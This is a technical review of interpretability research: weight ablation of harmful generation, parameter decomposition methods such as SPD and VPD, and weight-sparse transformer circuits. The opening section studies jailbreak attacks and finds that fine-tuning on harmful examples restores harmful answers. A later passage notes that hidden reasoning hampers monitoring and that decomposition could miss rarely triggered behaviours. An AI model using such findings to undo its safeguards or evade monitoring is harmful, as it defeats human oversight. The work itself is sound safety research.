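Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, deleted weights to study how chat models produce harmful answers when their safeguards fail. They estimated how much each weight contributed to such answers, excluded weights that were important for ordinary tasks, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. They tested three Llama and Qwen models under eight known kinds of attack on the safeguards, with harmful requests they had not used to choose the weights.

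Deleting about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in the smallest model (8 billion parameters), sharply reduced harmful answers in all three models. Deleting the next-highest-scoring weights or random weights of similar size did not have the same effect. The models largely kept their performance in mathematics, coding, reasoning and factual knowledge. Their ability to follow instructions declined most, partly because they became too cautious and refused some harmless requests, including questions about personal finance. Refusals don't fully explain the drop in harmful answers. When the researchers prevented a model from refusing, it often produced incoherent text in response to harmful requests.

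Removing weights chosen using only malware requests also reduced hate speech, adult content and instructions for physical harm. Orgad and colleagues excluded requests that belonged to both the category used to choose the weights and the category tested, so shared examples can't account for this. The weights for different harms overlapped substantially with each other, but hardly at all with the weights for answering trivia questions.

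Orgad and colleagues couldn't separate factual knowledge from other abilities in the same way, so the method doesn't find a removable set of weights for everything. Harmful generation was also harder to separate in models without safety training. Across checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, the separation developed gradually, especially once training began to reward preferred answers over rejected ones. They take this as strong evidence that safety training reorganises the weights, though they acknowledge that its effects are hard to distinguish from those of additional training in general.

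The deleted weights are necessary for most of the harmful answers but not sufficient, because a model that keeps only those weights doesn't work at all. They also don't contain the harmful knowledge. The edited models could still recognise harmful requests and explain why they were dangerous, and further training on harmful examples largely restored the ability to answer such requests. Orgad and colleagues could impair either the production of harmful answers or the refusal to give them while leaving the other largely intact, which is a double dissociation.

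## Decomposing weight matrices into functional parts

Before deleting or editing weights, researchers have to decide which weights belong together. Heads, neurons and single entries are units that the architecture supplies, and singular directions are always perpendicular, so none of them has to match one job in the model's computation. Parameter decomposition tries to learn better units. It writes the weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them on any one input:

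$$W = P_1 + P_2 + \dots + P_C$$

Suppose one part of a weight matrix closes brackets and another handles French verbs. On an English sentence with an open bracket, removing the French part should not change the model's prediction. If all of a model's weights could be split up this way, researchers could explain each prediction by the few parts that produce it, then combine those explanations into an account of the whole model. But a matrix can be written as a sum of parts in infinitely many ways, so the parts researchers find depend on the conditions they require those parts to meet.

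### From whole networks to rank-one pieces

The first method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), appeared in early 2025. Each part was a complete set of weights for the network, so a thousand parts took a thousand times as much memory as the network. For each input, APD used gradients to estimate the importance of every part, kept the $k$ most important parts and trained them to reproduce the network's output. Gradients are often a poor guide to what happens when a part is missing, and nobody knows in advance how many parts a real model uses. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) reports that APD worked only for a very narrow range of settings, even on toy networks.

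Their own method, SPD, uses much smaller parts. Each one, called a subcomponent, belongs to a single weight matrix and has rank one:

$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top$$

A subcomponent reads its input along $v_c$ and writes its output along $u_c$, like one term of a singular value decomposition. But the directions of different subcomponents don't have to be perpendicular, and there can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, so the method can separate features in superposition.

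SPD also defines importance by removal instead of by gradients. A subcomponent's causal importance on an input is 0 if removing all of it leaves the output unchanged, and 1 if removing any of it changes the output. Measuring this for every subcomponent on every input would take far too long, so small networks learn to predict it. SPD removes random amounts of the subcomponents with low predicted importance and trains the rest to give the original output.

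SPD worked well on networks whose parts researchers already knew. On a pentagon network like the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, it found five subcomponents, one for each feature. Their directions were right to three decimal places and their lengths to within about 1%, while APD's parts had been about 10% too short. In another toy network, 50 neurons compute 100 simple functions. SPD split the matrix that feeds the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function and each connected to many neurons, which shows that SPD can find units that aren't neurons.

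The two methods gave different results for the matrix that reads those neurons. APD divided it into 100 parts, roughly one per function, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that the network mostly uses together, effectively as one large part. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD's result was wrong because $k$ was badly chosen, which would mean that its parts looked meaningful but did not exist in the network.

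Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD only on toy networks. Others applied it to one layer of GPT-2 small, but did not test the parts against the most damaging removals, which random removals can miss. SPD also did nothing to prevent one subcomponent from performing several functions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the first of these methods to decompose a complete language model.

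### Why every combination has to be tested

Suppose a token has a logit of 2, and two of the parts that contribute to it add 3 and −3.

| Parts present | Logit |
|---|---|
| Both | 2 |
| Neither | 2 |
| Only the part that adds 3 | 5 |
| Only the part that adds −3 | −1 |

A test that removes both parts together finds no change and concludes that the model needs neither. Yet removing either one alone changes the logit by 3. VPD therefore treats parts as unimportant only if the output stays the same whichever combination of them one removes, including partial removals. It multiplies each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$ that can lie anywhere between the subcomponent's importance $g_c$ and 1:

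$$W' = \sum_c m_c\, u_c v_c^\top, \qquad g_c \le m_c \le 1$$

A part with an importance of 1 stays at full strength, and a part with an importance of 0 can have any strength. If both parts in the example had an importance of 0, their combined contribution would be $3(m_1 - m_2)$, which is zero only when the two masks are equal. Training would then have to raise the predicted importance of both.

Random masks can still underestimate the problem. With 100 such pairs, each adding 0.1 and −0.1, random masks typically shift the logit by only about 0.4 because most of the changes cancel. Keeping every positive part and removing every negative one shifts it by 10. VPD searches for combinations like this by repeatedly adjusting the masks in the direction that most increases the error. This method, called adversarial ablation, applies only to parts that the importance network has classified as unimportant.

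The strict test also rules out a decomposition that memorises the training data. Such a decomposition could have a separate part for every training text, each designed to produce the right output for its own text and labelled unimportant for all the others. It would reproduce the training data perfectly but reveal nothing about the weights. It fails the test when some of the supposedly unimportant parts are left on, because each adds an output meant for a different text.

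### How VPD trains the parts

VPD trains the subcomponents together with a causal importance network, a transformer that takes the original model's activations from all layers and predicts how important each subcomponent is at each position. For each batch of text, VPD masks the subcomponents based on these importances, runs the model with the masked weights and compares its predictions with the original model's. Training minimises a weighted sum of five terms.

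| Loss term | What it penalises | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | KL divergence from the original model under random masks | Unimportant parts can be absent in typical combinations |
| Adversarial reconstruction | KL divergence under the most damaging masks found | Unimportant parts can be absent in any combination |
| Importance minimality | High importance values | Each input needs few parts |
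| Frequency minimality | Parts that are important on many inputs | Each part does one simple job |
| Delta penalty | The gap between the original weights and the sum of the parts | The parts account for the weights |

Without the importance penalty, the importance network could make the reconstruction perfect by giving every part an importance of 1. The last term keeps the leftover matrix, $\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$, small. Counting $\Delta$ as an extra part makes the parts sum exactly to $W$.

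The frequency term is necessary because a rank-one part can still combine unrelated functions. If two parts write along the same direction $u$ but read different directions $v_1$ and $v_2$, their sum is $u(v_1+v_2)^\top$, which also has rank one. Suppose the merged part is important on 10% of tokens and the two separate parts are each important on 5%. The total frequency is the same either way, but a penalty that grows slightly faster than frequency is lower for the separate parts. With an exponent of 1.1, for instance, the penalty is 0.079 for the merged part and 0.074 in total for the two separate ones. Bushnaq and colleagues claim only that this measure of simplicity worked well enough, not that it is the best one.

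### A language model in ten thousand parts

The decomposed model has four layers, six heads per layer and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the embedding. VPD could use up to 38,912 subcomponents for the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices but kept only 9,972. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) mattered at any position in a text.

How well the parts reproduce the model depends on which parts are active. Only the first row of the table includes the leftover matrix. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

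| Parts switched on | Loss (nats) | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

A language model improves quickly at first and then very slowly, so a rise from 2.71 to 2.94 means that the parts VPD classes as important perform only as well as the model did after about an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that few researchers report this measure. The one comparison they know of is a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, which recovered 10% on it when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, whereas VPD's figures are for all the layers at once. The two models are too different for the comparison to be a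 strong test.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders trained on the same model. They replaced all four MLPs and measured how much the loss rose for a given number of active units. VPD did better whether they counted units per matrix, units per MLP or the total number of parameters in use. But VPD had been trained on the model's final predictions, while the transcoders had been trained to match each layer's activations. When the team trained and tested the methods on a range of matching objectives, VPD was no longer consistently ahead. The transcoders still did well mainly on the objective they had been trained on, while VPD's results held up on the others.

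VPD had a clearer advantage in how little its capacity affected the number of units it found. A larger transcoder tends to split a broad feature into narrower ones, so the features it finds depend partly on the size researchers choose. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied VPD's capacity from half to four times the original, the number of subcomponents in use hardly changed. The strict removal test should produce this result, because narrower pieces would interfere with one another whenever several were switched on.

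To judge whether the parts have coherent meanings, Bushnaq and colleagues showed a language model several texts on which a part was active and one on which it was not, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as ordinary transcoder features, but only after the team ignored importance values below 0.1. This seems reasonable given the last table, where parts with such low values add almost nothing to performance.

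### One behaviour in several heads

Attention is where learned parts differ most from the units the architecture supplies. The query matrix of a layer contains the queries of all its heads, so one subcomponent can act in several heads at once. If $u^h$ is the section of a subcomponent's output that belongs to head $h$, then the head's QK matrix is a sum over pairs of query and key subcomponents:

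$$W_{QK}^h = \sum_{c,\,c'} v_{Q,c}\,\big(u^h_{Q,c} \cdot u^h_{K,c'}\big)\, v_{K,c'}^\top$$

This model uses rotary position embeddings, so the product in brackets also depends on the distance between the two tokens.

In the second layer, one query subcomponent is important on 96.7% of tokens and one key subcomponent on 99.8%. Subcomponents that are important on nearly every token carry little information about a text's content, but they can carry information about distance. In several of the layer's six heads, the interaction between this query and key subcomponent is strong for the last few tokens and weak or negative for earlier ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues deleted the query subcomponent, average attention to recent tokens fell sharply. Deleting most other query subcomponents in the layer had very little effect.

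One of these heads gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and a researcher looking for a previous-token head would have stopped searching once they found it. The decomposition shows that other heads also attend to the previous token. The heads appear to read mostly different directions of the residual stream, so together they may carry forward more information than one head could.

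A second query subcomponent can be active without being important. It responds strongly to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seems", but it usually matters only after "it", "there" or "here", as in "there is". The two key subcomponents it mainly interacts with respond to exactly those words. After "she", the verb still activates the query subcomponent, but no key matches it, so removing the query subcomponent changes nothing. The detector is crude, because a verb can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

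### How the model chooses "her"

Bushnaq and colleagues then traced one prediction through all four layers. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that preserved this prediction under random and adversarial masks. They also used gradients to estimate how strongly each subcomponent influences the next.

The two strongest routes to "her" make sense. The first starts at "princess", where subcomponents of the first MLP respond to words about women. Attention in the fourth layer moves this information to "lost". Deleting the attention output subcomponent at the end of this route changes the model's top prediction to "his". The second route starts at "lost", where subcomponents that respond to verbs activate a subcomponent of the third MLP. This subcomponent makes pronouns that could follow a verb more likely.

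These routes are only a small part of the circuit, which has 150 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues also looked for a circuit without adversarial masks and found one with just six:

| Circuit | Probability of "her", other parts removed | Probability under adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The six parts are enough to predict "her" when everything else is removed, and they give it a higher probability than the whole model does. This is a warning sign because it means the small circuit leaves out whatever normally supports other answers. It is also a problem for other circuit research, much of which removes everything outside the circuit at once and reports how few parts remain. Even the larger circuit is incomplete, since adversarial masks still lower the probability it gives "her" to 0.443.

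The model handles "The prince lost his" in a similar way. Of the 150 subcomponents, 95 reappear at the same positions, including those for the verb but not those that carry "female". The six-part circuit for "his" contains subcomponents that respond to both sexes. That circuit still predicts "his" when given the princess prompt, so the model may treat male pronouns as the default.

### Rewriting emoticons by hand

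If a subcomponent does one job, changing its output should affect that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its output direction with one that promotes the letter "o", so that the model would turn every emoticon into a surprised face. The edit required no further training and worked as they had predicted.

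For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank additions to the same matrix, a common way to fine-tune a model with limited computing resources. An addition trained on only ten examples disturbed the model's predictions around emoticons less than the manual edit did, but disturbed its predictions on the rest of the dataset more. One trained on 947 examples beat the manual edit on both measures. Manual editing might therefore be useful where training examples are scarce. They acknowledge that they picked this task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it, so the result doesn't show how often such an edit is possible.

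### How far the parts can be trusted

VPD's main aim is a decomposition whose unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, but this holds only against a weak adversary. After 20 steps of searching for damaging masks, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats. It rose to 3.8 after 80 steps, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, by which point the model's predictions were unrelated to the original ones. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts are therefore essential.

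Bushnaq and colleagues expect better training to improve this, but they argue that complete robustness is the wrong aim. Even unused parts interfere slightly, and an adversary can combine thousands of these individually harmless effects into one that matters. A test that demanded perfect robustness would therefore reject a correct decomposition. They suggest requiring only that the parts withstand the removals researchers are likely to make. That standard is sensible for editing. However, the reason for the strict test was to allow explanations of single prompts to be combined into an explanation of the model, and the looser standard doesn't settle how much robustness that requires.

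The parts could also reflect the training objective as much as the model. VPD is designed to find parts that are few, rarely needed and of rank one, so finding them is not in itself evidence that the model computes this way. One check is to repeat the decomposition from a different random start. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026), the best-matching subcomponents from two such runs had average cosine similarities of 0.48 for output directions and 0.51 for input directions. These scores are much higher than unrelated directions would get, but below the score of 1 that identical parts would get.

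Bushnaq and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that every combination of subcomponents is a set of weights the original model could have, whereas a transcoder has a different architecture and can compute things the model cannot. They accept that a short description of the weights is only a proxy for a short description of the computation, and that they have no general measure of how simple a part is. Their circuits show how strongly one part influences another on a given prompt, but nobody could calculate the model's output from them.

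Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (*Weights Read and Write Features*, 2026) raise doubts about VPD on larger models. They applied it to one matrix from each of three models and repeated the odd-one-out test, in which guessing scores 20%. Their own method, ASPD, ties each subcomponent to one learned feature of the activations, which determines when the subcomponent is on. It also trains the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output rather than the model's final predictions.

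| Model | VPD | ASPD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Ignoring low importance values did not make VPD work in the two larger models. Its parts also worked poorly for editing. In Qwen-3-8B, removing the VPD parts most responsible for a feature was about as selective as removing random ones (a ratio of 0.9). The ratio for ASPD was 6.7.

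A competitor ran these tests on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues designed VPD for whole models, so better settings might improve its results. ASPD also drops the requirement they consider most important. It doesn't train unimportant parts to be removable in any combination, and its parts need not add up to the original weights. ASPD's scores show that its parts respond to coherent texts and allow selective edits, which is useful, but they don't show that the parts divide up the model's computation correctly.

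### Decomposing only what a task needs

One way to reduce the computation required is to decompose only the weights involved in a chosen set of inputs. Running VPD on those inputs alone gives unreliable parts, because the training doesn't constrain what the parts do on other text. Vigouroux and Sharkey instead train on two streams of text at once. On the target texts, the subcomponents have to reproduce the model's predictions while an adversary removes the leftover matrix. On ordinary text, the leftover matrix stays fully active and can perform most of the computation. Any computation that the target texts never use stays in the leftover matrix and isn't decomposed.

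After initial checks, including on toy networks, they applied this to CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, in the same four-layer model. They found 1,638 subcomponents, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made of only these subcomponents stayed fairly close to the original on CSS, diverging by about 0.6 nats. It diverged by 2 nats or more on every other language they tried. On English, it tended to repeat "the".

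A more exact test used two lines that are very common in Python programs, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In a 12-layer model, the method found 248 subcomponents. Some mattered for only one of the two lines, and removing them erased that completion while leaving predictions on other text almost unchanged. Vigouroux and Sharkey then swapped the output directions within two pairs of subcomponents, the only pairs they tried. The model now wrote "import numpy as pd" and "import pandas as np", even in the middle of real programs, and its output elsewhere hardly changed. The swap is better evidence than the reconstruction scores that the parts do what they appear to do, because training had never rewarded parts for being exchangeable in this way.

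The targeted parts were also more repeatable than parts from the full decomposition, at least for the two Python lines. But short memorised phrases are an easy case. If a model does the same job in two places, the method may find one and leave the other in the undivided remainder, where a researcher would not see it. An edit could then seem to remove an ability the model still has.

### Sparse factors and gradients

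Other methods drop some of VPD's conditions to save computation. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapts a technique for compressing models. It approximates each matrix by a product of two matrices, $W \approx AB$, whose entries are mostly zero. Column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ form one unit, which reads from a few entries of the input and writes to a few entries of the output. The method has no importance network, and its units are the same for every text.

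In tests on single matrices from models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, this method matched the accuracy of transcoders and of a modified VPD while using less than 1% of their training data. A version that uses no text at all also produced usable units. On four standard tasks, circuits made of these units had fewer nonzero weights than the alternatives for the same effect. In a circuit for comparing numbers, four of the six units that Yan and colleagues examined responded to numbers, quantities or measurements.

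Counting nonzero weights isn't a neutral measure of simplicity, because rotating the residual stream would make many of the zero weights nonzero. Errors also build up across layers. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 matrices of GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90. Further training of the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44, about the same as the loss of a model trained with few connections from the start, but the adjusted entries no longer come from the original weights alone.

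Local loss landscape decomposition, which Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed in 2025, looks for directions in the space of all weights such that a few of them can reconstruct the gradient for any one input. Each direction stands for a group of weights that tend to matter together. The method doesn't require removing parts during training, and it recovered known parts of toy networks. But a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the weights, so these directions may not predict the effect of removing a whole part.

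### Whether to decompose whole models

The researchers who developed VPD want to extend it to larger models and other kinds of network, but they don't describe it as nearly ready. Bushnaq and colleagues say that better adversarial searches, better importance networks and greater efficiency would help. Vigouroux and Sharkey estimate that the method would have to scale up by several orders of magnitude to handle the largest language models, with no known answers to check the result against.

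Anthropic has moved away from full decomposition as its main aim. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explains that the company's interpretability team long focused on decomposing models into understandable components and describing how these interact, but over the past year has prioritised work likely to affect AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from outside. Another is the growing number of incidents of unwanted behaviour whose causes need to be found. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's team announced a similar move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith and seven colleagues.

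Both reasons are about urgency, and neither is evidence that decomposition cannot work. A team that has to explain an incident this month can't wait for a complete account of the model, and may not need one. A complete account would matter more for ruling something out, such as a hidden behaviour that no test has triggered. VPD cannot yet do this, because it learns which parts are important from ordinary text and could miss a part that matters only after a rare trigger.

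Researchers at Goodfire also disagree with one another. Cammarata argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits without first training a second model to untangle them. If that is right, much of the effort of decomposing MLPs is unnecessary. But Cammarata's evidence comes mainly from neurons, while some of VPD's most distinctive findings concern attention. There, a single behaviour can be spread across several heads, so that no single unit of the architecture contains it.

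## Training models with few connections

Researchers can train a model so that its weights are easier to read, instead of using decomposition methods to look for simple parts in an already trained model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, by forcing nearly all of a transformer's weights to be exactly zero.

Each neuron in a sparse model reads from only a few dimensions of the residual stream, rather than all of them as in an ordinary model, so a researcher can list all its connections. The zero weights also give the stream's individual dimensions, or channels, a meaning they normally lack, because rotating the stream would make most of those weights nonzero. Training therefore favours keeping a concept in one channel over spreading it across many.

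### Forcing weights to zero

Training begins with an ordinary dense model. After every step, the training program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share it keeps shrinks over the first half of training, until only about one weight in a thousand remains in the sparsest models. Weights set to zero still receive updates, so they can return if they grow larger than those the program keeps.

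To keep the sparse weights readable, Gao and colleagues also let only a quarter of the activations at each location be nonzero. They added a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights would not have to store this information. Most of their models had eight layers and 2,048 channels, and they trained the models on Python code written by other OpenAI models.

To find out which parts of a model perform a task, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations. In one, the model has to continue with `.add` if a variable holds a set and `+=` if it holds a string. They then pruned the model separately for each task.

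The pruning works on nodes, each of which is a single neuron, a single entry of a head's query, key or value vector, or a channel that one layer reads or writes. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. Each node has a switch, and a node that is off outputs its average activation over the training data. An optimisation procedure turns off as many nodes as it can while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The weights don't change during pruning. The switch settings are the same for every prompt, so the result is a circuit for the task, whereas an attribution graph describes only one prompt.

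### How a model closes a quotation

Python strings can begin with a double or a single quotation mark and must end with the same kind. After `print("hello`, the model has to write `")`, and after `print('hello` it has to write `')`. Both `")` and `')` are single tokens. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

At the opening quotation mark, one neuron in the first MLP responds to `("` and another to `('`, and both write to the same two channels. One channel becomes positive for either kind of quotation mark, so it detects that a string has begun. The other becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so its sign indicates the type of mark.

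A later attention head then copies the type of quotation mark to the end of the string. Its query is a constant positive number and its key comes from the detector channel, so it attends mostly to the opening mark. Its value comes from the type channel, so the head's output is positive after a double mark and negative after a single mark. The unembedding turns this output into the matching closing token.

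| Connection | Edges |
|---|---|
| Opening tokens to the two neurons | 2 |
| The two neurons to the detector and type channels | 4 |
| Detector channel to the key, type channel to the value | 2 |
| Value to the head's output channel | 1 |

This account is slightly simplified, because the query is not quite constant. Fixing the query at one value raised the loss on the training data by 0.000026 nats, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147 nats. The two neurons and the head's query-key and value channels have 41 edges in total, including the nine that this circuit uses. Gao and colleagues think this is few enough that someone could find the circuit by following edges, without starting from a task.

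### An explanation that predicted a mistake

In another task, the model has to close a list with `]` or, if the list is inside another list, with `]]`. It does this with two attention heads. The first head attends equally to every token so far, and its value is active only on opening brackets. Its output is therefore an average:

$$\text{depth signal} \propto \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

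The second head uses this signal as its query. It also has a built-in option to attend to no token, which has a fixed score and absorbs the attention unless the signal is strong. The head therefore promotes `]]` only when the signal exceeds a threshold.

An average is a poor way to count because it depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.06. After 20 tokens, a flat list with one opening bracket gives a signal of 0.05 and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list also gives 0.05, which is below the threshold, so the model will probably write `]` by mistake.

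Gao and colleagues tested this on the full model, without pruning. As nested lists got longer, the signal weakened and the model began closing them with a single bracket. They also caused the opposite mistake by putting an extra opening bracket in a comment above a flat list. Dense models of similar ability failed in the same way, so the weakness isn't specific to sparse training. The test is stronger evidence than the circuit's success on its own task, because the lists that caused the failure were outside the data used for pruning.

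The bracket circuit was less tidy than the quotation circuit. To get a simple description, Gao and colleagues removed some apparently redundant parts by hand and rescaled two of the remaining nodes to compensate. The six channels in the description have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out have another 1,217. They could only partly explain the circuit for a third task, tracking the type of a variable. They had picked all three circuits for their apparent simplicity, but each still took about a day of work.

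### Smaller circuits at a high price

Circuits in a sparse model had, on average across the 20 tasks, about a sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same overall loss. Deleting only a task's circuit from the sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on that task. By these tests, the circuits are both sufficient and necessary.

Making a model of a given size sparser gave it smaller circuits but a higher loss. Making the model wider with the same number of nonzero weights improved both, because those weights could then be chosen from more possible connections. Training on more text generally lowered the loss but made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues report that this was still a challenge in November 2026.

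Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second this way, but calculations with scattered nonzero weights have to run on its other circuits, which can perform only about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues expect some savings from better software but say that sparse models can't become as efficient as dense ones. They therefore don't expect anyone to train a leading model that is sparse.

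Making activations sparse instead of weights takes less compute and can make neurons easier to describe, but each neuron is still connected to every channel. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories and let only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP fire at a time. Given descriptions of these neurons, a language model could predict with 87% accuracy when they fire, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss.

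### Bridges to dense models

Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a dense model, with a "bridge" between the two before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's residual stream into the sparse model's and back. Training rewarded accurate translation, and it also rewarded hybrid runs, which start in one model and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions.

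Researchers found a channel that recorded the type of quotation mark in a sparse model linked to a dense model by a bridge. They gave the dense model a string that opened with a double mark, calculated how the sparse model's channel would change if the mark were single, and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar edit made the dense model treat a line starting with `return` more like one starting with `while`, though the effect was weaker.

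These edits show that directions in the dense model correspond to the sparse model's channels and affect the dense model's predictions, but not that the dense model computes those directions with the same circuit. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and suggest saving computation by training bridged models only on text relevant to an important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

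Yan and colleagues avoid sparse training by splitting a dense model's matrices into sparse factors. Their version of GPT-2 small needed 21 million tokens of text to match the loss of an equally sparse model trained from scratch on 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good. On the other two, deleting the circuit affected the factorised model's performance but barely affected the sparsely trained model's. But Yan and colleagues trained both models themselves, and a different training recipe might have given the sparsely trained one better circuits.

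### Circuits the full model doesn't use

A circuit that solves a task after pruning may not be how the full model solves it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories and mostly reproduced the main result. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense one on two tasks. On a third, only two of the three sparse models did, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, but Drori found four kinds of problem when comparing them with the full models.

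The pruning could find a circuit for a task the model had never learned. In the original task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" to match a name, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he". Drori changed the answers to nonsense, so that "is" was correct after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes were enough to give the nonsense answers a probability of over 95%. The nonsense task was harder than the real one, which needed about 10 nodes. But a method that finds only what a model actually does should have found no circuit for the nonsense task. One explanation is that the pruning can delete selected nodes from groups that normally cancel each other out.

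Some circuits also left out important attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends strongly from the end of the sentence to the name. The circuit for the pronoun task contained none of that head's queries or keys, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the remaining value nodes were active almost only on names. It therefore shows what information the head copies but not how the full model finds it.

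Other nodes changed their function. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. Another distinguished questions from statements only after pruning.

The fourth problem was that many pruned circuits failed on new prompts. Drori used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. In all the sentences used for pruning, the two names had different genders, so a circuit could succeed by matching the first name or by choosing the opposite of the second. The two methods give different answers when the names have the same gender, as in "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where only the first method gives "him". The full model chose correctly in 81% of such cases, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss,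 and many of these produced a circuit that was almost always wrong on same-gender sentences.

### The layer-normalisation loophole

Drori traced part of the problem to layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before the final prediction. Suppose the full model's stream has a length of 100, with 10 along the direction that promotes the right answer. Rescaling the stream to a length of 1 reduces that component to 0.1. If pruning removes most of what the other nodes write to the stream, its length might fall to 5, with 2 along that direction. Rescaling then gives 0.4, so the pruned circuit has four times the full model's effect on the prediction, despite contributing a fifth as much before rescaling.

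To prevent this, Drori ran the full model first and reused its scaling factors in the pruned one. In the example, the circuit's component would then be only 0.02. Circuits then had to be much larger to reach a given loss, which suggests that many of the small ones had relied on the rescaling. But reusing the scaling factors didn't reliably make circuits more faithful. In the larger of two models, circuits found this way did better on sentences with two names of the same gender, but in the smaller model they did worse.

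Drori set deleted nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their averages. Drori chose zero because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that averages might have given more faithful ones. With averages, even the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Because the methods differed, the four failures don't prove that the OpenAI circuits are equally unreliable. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not fully pass a stricter test that replaces a deleted node's activation with values from other texts instead of one fixed average.

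As Drori points out, these results are evidence against the pruning method, not sparse training. Choosing a misleading subset of a sparse model's nodes does not change the model's weights. But researchers also used pruning to measure the sixteenfold difference in circuit size, so they need to measure it again with a method that finds faithful circuits. In a reply to Drori, a researcher working on parameter decomposition proposed testing circuits with adversarial ablation, as VPD does.

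### Describing weights one at a time

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, tests whether a short rule can predict, across all the text a model normally handles, when a single weight matters. The study uses neither tasks nor pruning.

For each weight in a sample from the MLP layers, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim set the weight to zero and recorded where in the text the model's predictions changed most. They showed these places to a language model, which wrote 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. A rule might be "the current token is 'import' or 'from'". To test a rule, they deleted the weight everywhere except where the rule holds, then everywhere except where it doesn't. If $L_0$ is the original loss and $L_{\text{off}}$ the loss without the weight, the two scores are

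$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}, \qquad \text{inverse} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{not rule}} - L_0}{L_{\text{off}} - L_0}$$

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.000 to 2.010. If restoring it only where the rule holds brings the loss down to 2.001, the recovery is 0.9. If restoring it everywhere else brings the loss down to 2.009, the inverse is 0.1. A good rule has a high recovery and a low inverse, so its overall score is the smaller of the recovery and one minus the inverse. Here both are 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and holds at no more than half of all positions. A random rule that holds at half of positions would score about 0.5.

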